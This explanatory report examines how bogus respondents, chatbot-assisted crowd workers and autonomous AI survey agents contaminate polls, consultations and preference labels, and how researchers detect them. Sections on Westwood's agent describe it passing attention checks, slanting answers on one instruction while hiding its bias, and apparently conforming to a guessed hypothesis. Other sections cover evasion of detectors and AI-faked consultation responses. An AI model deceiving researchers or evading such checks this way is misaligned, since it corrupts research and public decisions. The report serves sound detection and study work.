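| 10% | 13.5% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 51.5% | 1.03 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 1.00 |

An error of 1.5 points on an evenly divided question is well within what people expect of a poll, but a four-point error on a view that nobody holds could become a news story. Pew Research Center's 2024 analysis *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* lists several rare beliefs and behaviours that opt-in surveys have exaggerated because of bogus respondents, including swallowing bleach to protect against COVID-19 and support for political violence.

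The Putin result in the crowdsourced sample provides a rough check on whether 80% is a realistic value for q. With 7% bogus respondents, a true figure of 11% and a reported figure of 16%, the formula gives a q of about 83%. Because the published percentages are rounded, anything from about 70% to 97% would fit.

Even without a lean towards "yes", false answers can make a rare opinion look more popular. If the 5% clicked at random, they would still turn a true 2% into 4.4%. With two AI answers, random clicking instead shrinks the difference between their scores.

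A larger sample doesn't help either, although it did with the weakened experiments on Mechanical Turk. A poll of 1,000 people that finds 5.9% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With 10,000 people, the margin shrinks to about half a point but the result is still around 5.9%, so the pollster becomes more confident in the wrong number.

### Why young and Hispanic adults looked so unusual

Polls often report results for parts of the population, and the bogus respondents may not be spread evenly among them. Suppose that a group makes up a share g of the honest respondents, and that bogus respondents claim to belong to it at a rate h. The contamination rate within the group is:

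εh / ((1 − ε)g + εh)

If 5% of the whole sample is bogus and half of the bogus respondents claim to belong, a view that 2% of the group really holds would come out like this:

| Group's share of honest respondents | Bogus share within the group | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 11% |
| 10% | 21% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 46% |

The calculation keeps q at 80% and assumes that claiming to belong is independent of claiming the view. People who say "yes" to everything will claim both, so the real problem is worse than calculated.

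Something like this happened in the 2019 surveys, which asked about being Hispanic in a separate yes-or-no question. Of the bogus respondents, 30% said yes, compared with 10% of all respondents. About 4% of the full sample was bogus, so around 12% of the people who said they were Hispanic must have been bogus.

Later Pew studies found the same weakness in estimates for young adults. Pew Research Center (2023) compared survey results for different groups with trusted benchmarks on 25 variables, and the opt-in samples had large errors for Hispanic adults and people aged 18 to 29. Opt-in panels are sold partly on supplying many interviews with hard-to-reach groups cheaply, which may contribute to the errors. Pew suggests that bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions that would otherwise end the survey before they earned anything, though it says the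 exact reasons are hard to establish.

To measure the problem, Pew asked people about claims that were almost certain to be false. These questions work like the rare-trait questions on Mechanical Turk, but the true rate is so close to zero that nearly every "yes" is an error. In February 2022, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve per cent of adults under 30 said they did, as did 24% of respondents who identified as Hispanic and 2% of those who didn't. If the true rate, p, is zero, the formula reduces to εq. Since q can't exceed 100%, at least 24% of the supposed Hispanic respondents gave a false answer. If bogus respondents said "yes" 80% of the time, they would make up 30% of that group.

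Another comparison used 16 yes-or-no questions about topics such as smoking, high blood pressure and collecting Social Security. Young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were significantly more likely than others to answer "yes" to ten or more, a combination that is very rare in real life. Very few people of any age did so in the surveys with randomly recruited panels.

The best-known case is an opt-in poll from December 2023, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Newspapers and social media spread the result widely. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* attributes the poll to YouGov and The Economist. In January 2024 Pew asked five of the poll's questions, with the same wording, to 5,140 members of its own panel, who are recruited by address. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth,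 the same as in every other age group.

Pew disliked the agree-or-disagree wording because it encourages people to agree. But Pew used the same wording in its own survey, so the wording alone can't explain a gap of 17 points. If Pew's 3% is the true rate and 80% of bogus respondents agree (q = 80%), about 22% of the poll's young respondents would have to be bogus. That is somewhat more than the 15% implied by the same age group's answers to the submarine question.

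The same poll's result on abortion is harder to explain this way. It found that 48% of adults under 30 thought abortion should be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, while Pew found 23% when it repeated the question. To produce that gap, about a third of the young sample would have to be bogus even if every bogus respondent chose one of those answers. If only 80% of them did (a q of 80%), the share would have to be 44%. Pew argues that bogus respondents account for the differences between the polls, but it inferred their presence from the pattern of results rather than identifying them individually. The honest young people in the opt-in poll may also have differed from other young Americans.

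### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

In October 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care opened a public consultation on plans to ban tobacco sales for life to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 and to make vaping less attractive to children, partly by restricting disposable vapes. The public and organisations had eight weeks to respond through an online form. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department received 118,756 responses, judged 90,835 of them (76%) to be the work of bots, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

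Of the accepted respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% agreed that there should be restrictions, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know. In a study published in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore calculated that 81.3% would have appeared to disagree if the department had also counted the flagged responses. The mixture formula gives a similar figure of 80.7%, with an ε of 76.5%, a p of 18% and a q of nearly 100%. The small difference is probably due to genuine respondents who skipped the question.

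Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, describes what the researchers learned through a freedom of information request. None of the 90,835 flagged responses contained written comments, although the form had 27 boxes for them. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes. The same number listed social media as where the respondent had heard about the consultation.

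The department said it recognised the bots because their data did not fit the path a person filling in the form by hand would have followed. Many responses were also duplicates, arriving in rapid succession from a small number of IP addresses. The department has not published its exact method.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's work. It refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, and then refused to release technical and demographic data about the flagged ones, citing legal exemptions. It eventually gave them a summary and the answers themselves, which don't show where or when each response was sent.

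The near-identical answers make automatic submission very likely, but they are weaker evidence that no real people were involved. A campaign website that filled in the form for each visitor could leave similar traces, including the few IP addresses and the references to social media. Organised campaigns are common in this area. In an earlier UK consultation on plain cigarette packaging, they produced 665,989 of the 668,433 responses. The department may also have missed some bots, in which case the 79.6% is contaminated too.

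Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore write that the scale and uniformity of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and they point to the tobacco industry's history of manipulating consultations. But they say they do not have enough information to name a source, a motive or a commercial sponsor.

Among respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, which is some reason for caution about blaming tobacco companies. Sellers of disposable vapes had more to lose, but the form did not ask about links to the vaping industry.

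The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but the study does not specify what kind of program they used. A simple script could tick three boxes thousands of times.

### Wanting the fee and wanting the result

Bogus poll respondents and whoever sent the vaping responses each skewed results in one direction, but probably for different reasons. Someone who takes surveys for money wants to qualify, finish and get paid. They don't care about the poll's result, and any lean in their answers comes from guessing what the buyer wants to hear. When Pew asked what people would like leaders in Washington to get done, 117 respondents pasted in text from online biographies of George Washington. They took some trouble to give an acceptable answer, but they weren't trying to promote a cause.

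Consultations don't pay respondents, so whoever sent the 90,835 responses can't have done it to earn money for completing the form. The sender concentrated on a single policy and ignored almost every question about anything else. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* describes a more recent case. The broadcaster NOS and the journalism platform Pointer found that the tobacco company had used AI to generate hundreds of fake responses from "citizens" opposing tougher European rules on vapes. Vapes and other alternatives to cigarettes bring in 40% of the company's revenue.

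In the formula, the error is ε(q − p). For people who answer for money, q depends on habit, and ε depends on how many of them the panel lets in. Someone who wants to change the result can set q to 0% or 100%, whichever favors their side, and increase ε until the result changes. People who rate AI answers can have either motive. A contractor may want only the fee for each comparison, while a voter in a public ranking of chatbots may want a particular company to win.

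The motive also affects which defences work. A buyer can refuse to pay for bad responses, or include a trick question about nuclear submarines to catch people who say "yes" to everything. Neither would stop a campaigner who expects no payment and can answer every other question sensibly.

The sender in the UK case was not that careful. About 17,000 extra votes against restrictions would have brought the accepted responses to a tie, and the sender submitted more than five times that many. Fewer responses, with more of the form filled in and sent from many different addresses, would have been much harder to distinguish from the real ones.

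## Survey workers who consult chatbots

Before chatbots, people who took surveys only for the money often revealed themselves through irrelevant written answers, such as "GOOD STUDY" or a pasted biography of George Washington. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave them a quick way to write a fluent, relevant answer to almost any question, and researchers soon tried to measure how many survey workers were using it.

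### The 2023 summarising experiments

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of chatbot use among Mechanical Turk workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost when people retell it, so they already had summaries from before ChatGPT existed. It was also tempting to give to a chatbot, because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

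The team collected 46 different summaries and trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to recognise AI writing. The training material included 128 of the old human summaries and 320 new ones that ChatGPT wrote from the workers' instructions. On summaries held back from training, the classifier was right 99% of the time. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

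The classifier put the chance of AI writing above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 (33%). The study's estimate of 33–46% reflects only the choice between these two cut-offs. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The task page also recorded keystrokes, which gave the team a separate check on the classifier. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed in full. It labelled as AI-written ten of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, often pieces of the abstract.

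A larger team repeated the task on Prolific that July. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), they estimated that workers had used AI for about a third of 168 summaries. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. In some versions, they asked workers directly to avoid AI, and in others they asked indirectly, by requesting a summary in the workers' own words. In some, they also made AI harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated rate of AI use in each version.

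| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut the estimate by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect.

Afterwards the team asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Among workers who faced no hurdle, the direct request lowered the share who admitted using it from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Each version had about 80 workers, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the request did more to stop people admitting AI use than to stop them using it. The team also had strong evidence against 31 workers, such as pasted text containing traces of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted using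 it.

The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for human summaries. A buyer who only wants a good summary might welcome the help, but the 2019 researchers wanted to know how people summarise, so a summary from ChatGPT is useless to them, however good it is. Anyone who pays for people's opinions or preference labels has the same problem.

### Why estimates run from 0% to 35%

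Later studies produced very different figures. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed them and found published estimates from 0% to 35%.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of task. The summarising experiments produced the highest estimates, and their designers had picked the task partly because chatbots do it well. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) likewise places tasks with a lot of text at the highest risk. An ordinary survey gives people less reason to ask for help. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They suspected AI use by 8% of 50 participants, and by none of another 50 whom they had asked not to use it. That zero is a loose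 estimate, since a true rate of 6% would produce no cases in a group of 50 about one time in 20.

Some studies count everyone who has ever used AI to answer a survey, while others count only use in the survey at hand. The sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of their Prolific participants had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. That figure counts someone who used AI in one survey out of a thousand the same as someone who uses it every time. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that fewer than 10% of the roughly 800 participants used AI very frequently.

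Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. For instance, in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla and colleagues (2025) observed up to 45% of participants copying or pasting text. This figure is at most an upper limit on AI use, because people also copy a word to look it up or move their own sentences around.

The platform can matter more than any of this. When Xu and Malkin ran the same drone survey on Mechanical Turk, they suspected 83.7% of 49 participants, well above the 0–35% range. About 41% of those participants had closely related IP addresses, so some may have been working together or been one person with several accounts.

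### Matching chat histories to survey records

All these estimates infer AI use from what people admit or from traces in their answers. Sehgal and colleagues could read the conversations with the chatbot.

In July 2026, researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. About a fifth of the workers, chosen at random, were asked directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% of this group said yes.

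The rest took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing it individually. Each person reads a short list of statements and reports only how many are true. A random half of the participants get the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the average count is 1.20 without that statement and 1.34 with it, the statement must be true of about 14% of people. In this survey, everyone saw two lists, one of which included the statement about AI, and the team averaged the two results to get an estimate of 14.2%, with a margin of error from 9.7% to 18.7%. If many people had lied when asked directly, the list estimate should have been clearly higher than the direct one, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

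In an earlier, unrelated study, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories. The team invited them to upload their Prolific records too, without telling them why it had picked them. Of the 425 who did, 408 had usable records. These 408 people made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 each.

The team matched the two sets of records by time and found 12,564 submissions (1.76%) during which the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message. It then used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to identify exchanges in which ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of the study. Explaining the instructions did not count, nor did polishing an answer whose substance the worker had already provided. That left 7,100 affected submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with a margin of error from 0.72% to 1.32%.

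To check the model's labels, the lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand, and 88 of the labels matched. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. That is good but not excellent, and a second human reader would have made the test stronger. The model's errors can't have hidden a large problem in these records, because the rate would have been only 1.76% even if every overlapping submission had been AI-assisted.

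About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The heaviest users, 21 people who made up 5% of the workers, produced 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT, an average of about 217 each. Without them, the overall rate of ChatGPT use across submissions would have been 0.40%.

The 68% figure casts doubt on the survey's 11% and 14%. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, the share among all workers would be at least 43%. The donors may have completed more studies than the surveyed workers. But many of the surveyed workers had probably also forgotten a single use years ago, or didn't think of it as help. A list experiment protects people who are embarrassed to say yes, but it can't correct for forgetting.

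The 1% estimate may be off for several reasons. The team saw only ChatGPT histories, although 76.5% of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month. If donors used other chatbots for as many submissions as ChatGPT, with no overlap, the rate would be 2%. The donors were also volunteers, and workers who regularly break the rules have good reason not to share the evidence. Those who declined to upload their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, which slightly eases this concern. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users are probably more likely than other workers to consult it during a study. The researchers say they can't tell whether these biases make the estimate too high or too low overall, and they studied only Prolific.

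This study found 1% where Xu and Malkin found 8% on the same platform, but the 1% covers every kind of study, including many that probably asked for no writing. About 4,080 of the affected submissions involved a free-form answer. If one submission in ten called for such an answer, the rate among those would be nearly 6%. The 1% figure is therefore not a safe estimate for a study with several essay questions.

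### What AI assistance does to results

A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not have read the material that an experiment is testing. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) looked for such workers among 928 participants in three Prolific studies from mid-2025. They flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% had submitted text they apparently had not typed themselves, despite measures to deter cheating.

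These participants performed up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so a researcher who judged people by their answers would have ranked them among the best. But their replies to questionnaire scales were less consistent, and they were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant.

In the team's simulations, this much undetected cheating made measured effects 10% smaller and raised the required sample by up to 30%. The attenuation formula for inattentive workers on Mechanical Turk gives a similar result. If 9% of participants ignore the treatment, the measured effect shrinks to 91% of its true size and the study needs about 21% more people. If the cheaters also score one standard deviation higher than everyone else, the answers vary more and the study needs about 31% more people.

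In a poll, the direction of the error matters more. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by the political scientists Sean Westwood and Samuel Frederick, in which AI assistance by 4.4% of respondents inflates an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. By the polling formula, ε(q − p), the AI-assisted answers would have to differ from the honest ones by about 52 points. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that 4.4% is probably too high, because there is no sign that Westwood and Frederick applied the usual quality checks first. (One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.) If 1% of respondents used AI and the gap were still 52 points, the error would be about half a point.

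Chatbots can also make people look more alike than they are. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared AI-written answers with human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT. Zulkey reports that the AI answers were more neutral and abstract, and included less dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. Xu worries that a workplace survey full of such answers could make it seem that there is no discrimination.

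The researchers generated those AI answers themselves, so the comparison can't show how much workers edit a chatbot's reply before submitting it. But among the summaries from Prolific workers, the apparently AI-written ones were also more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave them a similarity score of 45.6%, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

Chatbot use may not affect every group's answers equally. In the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to report using AI. A study comparing Republicans' and Democrats' views could find a difference that partly reflects how much each group used chatbots.

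### Detecting and discouraging AI use

Pasting was the most useful evidence in the drone survey. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who had copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere. They also flagged anyone who had pasted text at least once for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using AI. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", words from a pop-up on ChatGPT's page, and deleted them before submitting. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, but 38.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants did.

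Two questions also helped distinguish the flagged participants from the others. When asked who they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the 153 others. When asked about the shape of a red ball, flagged participants usually wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

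Other differences between the two groups are harder to interpret. The flagged participants were more comfortable with drones filming them in places like bedrooms, and only 67% of them passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so comparing the groups is nearly the same as comparing the platforms. Every chatbot the researchers tried got the comprehension question right, so many of the flagged workers had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves.

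Asking people on Prolific not to use AI reduced the number of suspected AI users from four in 50 to none, though the difference could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the estimated share of AI users from 83.7% to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had switched off the script that blocked pasting. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

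Researchers can catch some AI-written answers by reading them, but not reliably. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun and colleagues, 2024), students familiar with computer science could tell AI text from human text about 76% of the time. Automatic detectors failed once the AI text had gone through a service designed to disguise it, and many survey answers are too short for a detector. Prolific warns in its guidance that typing records, used alone, can wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes.

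Clearer questions might prevent some of this chatbot use. Many of the AI users in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero turned to a chatbot when they found the instructions confusing, though the most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts.

### Choices, ratings and payment

Most of these methods need a written answer, but a preference label is a single click, which looks the same whether the labeller read both responses or asked a chatbot which was better.

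In the 2025 journal version of their article, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro predicted that workers would start using AI on multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already. Sehgal and colleagues found in the chat histories that workers do. Of the affected submissions, 52.6% involved a choice, a rating or another answer in a fixed format, such as a number, and about 55% involved something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. The researchers do not report how many submissions fell into both groups, and some of the fixed-format answers were factual, so it isn't clear how many resembled a preference label.

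Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended questions. Yichi Zhang and colleagues point out that methods based on writing style don't suit multiple-choice labels, which contain too little text to analyse. A buyer can still record how often a worker leaves the survey page, but this is weak evidence of AI use. In the drone survey, predicting AI use from frequent tab switches was right for 79.9% of participants, while assuming that nobody had used AI would have been right for 76.9%.

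Workers also risked little by using AI. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same as the 99.7% for unassisted ones. In the chat histories, 60 submissions that were either paid or rejected came from studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. They probably didn't notice most of the AI use. Approval rates are therefore as poor a measure of AI use on Prolific as they were of careless work on Mechanical Turk.

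AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes time and concentration, so the rate of AI assistance in preference labeling could well be higher than 1%.

Because so few people account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining the evidence about each worker across many studies. A company that buys thousands of labels from the same person can do this more easily than a researcher who meets each participant once. It also has more at stake with each person. If 20 labellers share a project equally and one asks a chatbot about every pair, 5% of the labels are no longer human judgements.

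## The AI agent that passed survey checks and the dispute about real cases

A worker who consults a chatbot still has to sit through each survey, which limits how many they can finish in a day. An autonomous survey agent doesn't have this limit because it needs nobody at the keyboard. In late 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that such an agent could pass the checks survey researchers rely on. His critics mostly accept that this is possible, but disagree with him about how often it happens in real surveys.

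### What Westwood tested

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) ran his agent mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each run, he had it answer as an invented person with a specified age, education, income, home state and political party. The instructions were about 500 words long and contained no advice on particular questions.

The main test used 20 attention checks from published research. Westwood gave each one to the agent 300 times, with a new invented person each time, for a total of 6,000 trials. The agent failed ten trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made no mistakes on 18 of the 20 checks.

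It did equally well on other kinds of check. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president, so a question like Pew's about nuclear submarines would not have exposed it. Its answers were also consistent with each other. The average rent it reported rose from $591 a month for the poorest invented people to $2,154 for the richest, and it handled personality questions with reversed meanings well, which many of the server-farm workers in 2018 had not. Some results were odd: the agent knew roughly 75% of American state capitals, which Westwood considers too many for a typical person, and it never agreed with either of two statements about wanting chaos.

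Westwood's 99.8% figure is the rate at which a language model answers attention checks correctly, although 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent "evaded detection 99.8 percent of the time". To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers by giving the questions straight to the model, without the part of the software that operates a web page. He showed separately that the complete agent could fill in a survey on Qualtrics, a widely used survey program, but nobody knows how often a survey company would have let it through.

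Operating a real web page may be harder than answering a list of questions. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a test at the survey company Prolific in which five agents completed a whole online survey. The agents passed its attention checks 68% of the time, compared with 86% for people. The test used different agents and questions from Westwood's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a 68% pass rate still makes attention checks a poor way to find agents.

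### Changing the answers with one sentence

Westwood then tested whether someone could use the agent to bias survey results in a chosen direction. When he asked it to name America's main military rival, it chose China in 86.3% of runs. After he added one sentence telling it never to give an answer that was negative toward China, the figure fell to 11.7%, and most of the other answers were Russia.

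A similar instruction to favour one political party changed how the agent said it would vote for president in 2028. The Republican share was 38.3% without the instruction, 97.3% when told to favour Republicans and 1% when told to favour Democrats. The agent still reported its assigned party, so a pollster checking the balance of Democrats and Republicans in the sample would have seen nothing wrong.

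The agent could also skew an experiment without being told to. Westwood gave it a well-known study that asks people whether they would support an American military strike on another country. Some participants read that the country is a democracy, and others read that it isn't. The hypothesis is that people are more willing to attack a non-democracy, and the agent guessed this in at least 84% of runs when asked afterwards what the study was about. Its support for a strike was 57% for the non-democracy and 23% for the democracy, a gap of 34 points. Among people in an earlier repeat of the study, the gap was 9 points (50% and 41%).

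On Mechanical Turk, respondents who ignored the treatment made effects look smaller. Agents like this one could make them look larger. If a share ε of the sample consists of agents that show an effect of τ′, while people show the true effect τ, then:

measured effect = (1 − ε)τ + ετ′

If AI agents made up 10% of respondents, the measured effect would rise from 9 points to 11.5 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34). A researcher would have little reason to suspect the result, since it would be in the expected direction and of a believable size.

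Westwood interprets the larger gap as the agent conforming to the hypothesis it had guessed, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because he did not compare runs where the agent knew the hypothesis with runs where it didn't. The original study dates from 2013, so the model may have learned its conclusion from published articles, or its picture of how Americans think about democracies may be cruder than people's. The inflated effect would be just as misleading in either case. In a second study, about attitudes to welfare, the inflation was only 3 points.

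### How few fake respondents could reverse a poll

In his best-known calculation, Westwood used seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. He found that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents, all supporting the trailing candidate, would have changed which candidate led.

A candidate's lead in supporters is the percentage lead multiplied by the number of respondents. A one-point lead among 1,599 people is 16 supporters, so adding 16 fake supporters of the rival produces a tie and a 17th reverses the lead. Reversing a three-point lead takes 49 fake supporters. Westwood's range of 10 to 52 therefore corresponds to leads of about 0.6 to 3.2 points, and the fake respondents would make up between 0.6% and 3.1% of the enlarged samples.

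Those shares are smaller than the 4% to 7% of respondents that Pew found to be bogus in opt-in and crowdsourced samples in 2019. Pew's bogus respondents had little effect on questions that divided the parties because they said yes to both sides, whereas Westwood's AI respondents would all vote the same way.

The numbers are also small partly because the election was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, the margin of error on the gap between two candidates is nearly five points, so chance alone could easily put the wrong one ahead. Westwood calculated that 55 to 97 fake respondents would push the new lead outside the margin of error. That is 45 more than the 10 to 52 needed to change the leader, but 45 extra votes give a lead of less than three points. He seems to have used the margin for a single candidate's share, which is about half as wide as the margin for the gap. With the margin for the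 gap, it would take roughly 80 extra votes.

Averaging several polls reduces random error but does not remove the bias from fake respondents who lean one way. Westwood simulated ten polls, five of them infiltrated by an attacker. Fewer than 30 fake respondents in each of those five samples of 1,500 made a narrow lead in the average look like a tie. This is consistent with simple arithmetic, because 30 fake responses in 1,500 move one poll by two percentage points, and moving half the polls by two points moves the average by one.

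### An agent with a link and an agent with an account

All these calculations assume that the fake respondents are already in the sample. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood never showed how they would get there, and that he treats different threats as one. A person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer is still a person with a single account. An agent can complete a survey when its operator gives it the link, and this is the only threat Westwood demonstrated. It is much harder for agents to stay in a managed panel undetected, because each one needs an account, a believable history and regular invitations.

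This objection seems right. In his introduction, Westwood relies partly on the 34% figure from Zhang, Xu and Alvero to support the claim that AI fraud is already occurring, but that figure is about people consulting chatbots, not about agents. He does acknowledge that an attacker would have to create accounts and that the panel would have to pick them, and he writes that he is not claiming that agents dominate survey panels.

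Needing an invitation makes it much harder to get agents into a poll. If a panel invites its 100,000 members at random, agents would need to hold roughly 600 to 3,100 accounts to make up 0.6% to 3.1% of a poll. Fewer would be enough if the agents accepted every invitation while most people ignored theirs. Companies such as Prolific check identity documents and compare each account's behaviour across many surveys, so opening hundreds of accounts for agents would be far harder than running an agent once. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Leib Litman, who co-founded the rival company CloudResearch, compared the difference to that between "taking money out of a piggy bank" and taking it out of a bank vault.

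Some surveys are open to anyone who has the link. In September 2025, researchers in Australia advertised a survey about foot care through social media and professional groups, expecting about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 by the fourth, most of which they suspected were AI-generated. They may be right, but an ordinary script could equally produce that many responses, as in the UK consultation on vaping.

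Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code, which made his claims impossible to check. The complaint is only partly fair, because Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore check the 99.8% figure, but not how the full agent would perform on a live platform, which is the point in dispute.

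### The exchange in PNAS

Westwood's article appeared in the journal PNAS, and the argument continued there in February 2026. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from surveys to behavioural research. In the title of their reply letter, Westwood and Samuel Frederick called AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial".

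Their evidence was an audit of one platform, in which they checked people's typing speed and pasting for signs of AI use. Those signs point most naturally to people copying answers from a chatbot. The audit may show that AI-assisted responses are common, but it can't show that agents like Westwood's are. Rothschild and colleagues had already questioned the letter's rate of AI assistance, and they added that the letter omitted the survey questions, the sampling method and the details of the analysis. They sent their reply to PNAS three days after the letters appeared. The journal rejected it in May, and they published it themselves without changes.

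### Looking for agents on ten platforms

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific and one of Rothschild's co-authors, led a much larger search for agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detector built by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the samples, but about 16% of the 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The study's abstract gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk. Sehgal and colleagues also put agents at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, citing earlier work rather than measuring it themselves. Their own 1% estimate is for people consulting ChatGPT.

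The detector looks for signs that software is operating the web browser, so unlike most methods for finding AI text, it also works on multiple-choice questions. To test it, Prolific ran five agents through a survey 25 times each. Four were commercial products based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and Prolific's engineers built the fifth to avoid detection. The detector flagged all 125 agent runs and none of the 124 people in the comparison group.

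That is a good result, but with no mistakes in about 125 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.4%, which is higher than the rate Gordon's team found on most platforms. More importantly, a detector that recognises an agent once will probably recognise it in all 25 runs, so the validation is closer to five separate tests than 125. It also can't show whether the detector would recognise an agent built by someone else.

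Gordon's team also doubted that the flagged responses came from modern AI agents. Those responses were inconsistent, showed poor comprehension and scored badly on honesty, whereas three chatbots that the team ran through the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripts that fill in forms without processing what the questions mean.

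In 2018, researchers saw similar nonsense on Mechanical Turk and blamed bots, but most of it came from people abroad. Gordon's team had better evidence, because their detector examines the browser and doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. But Prolific validated the detector on its own most highly rated participants, who probably use ordinary home computers. The detector's error rate could be higher for people who work through rented servers, as many did on Mechanical Turk.

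Westwood had declined an invitation to join the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody could verify the claims because the company had not given outside researchers access to its detector. Prolific funded the study, two of the authors are Prolific employees, and another used to advise the company. The others are academics who said Prolific had not paid them for their contributions.

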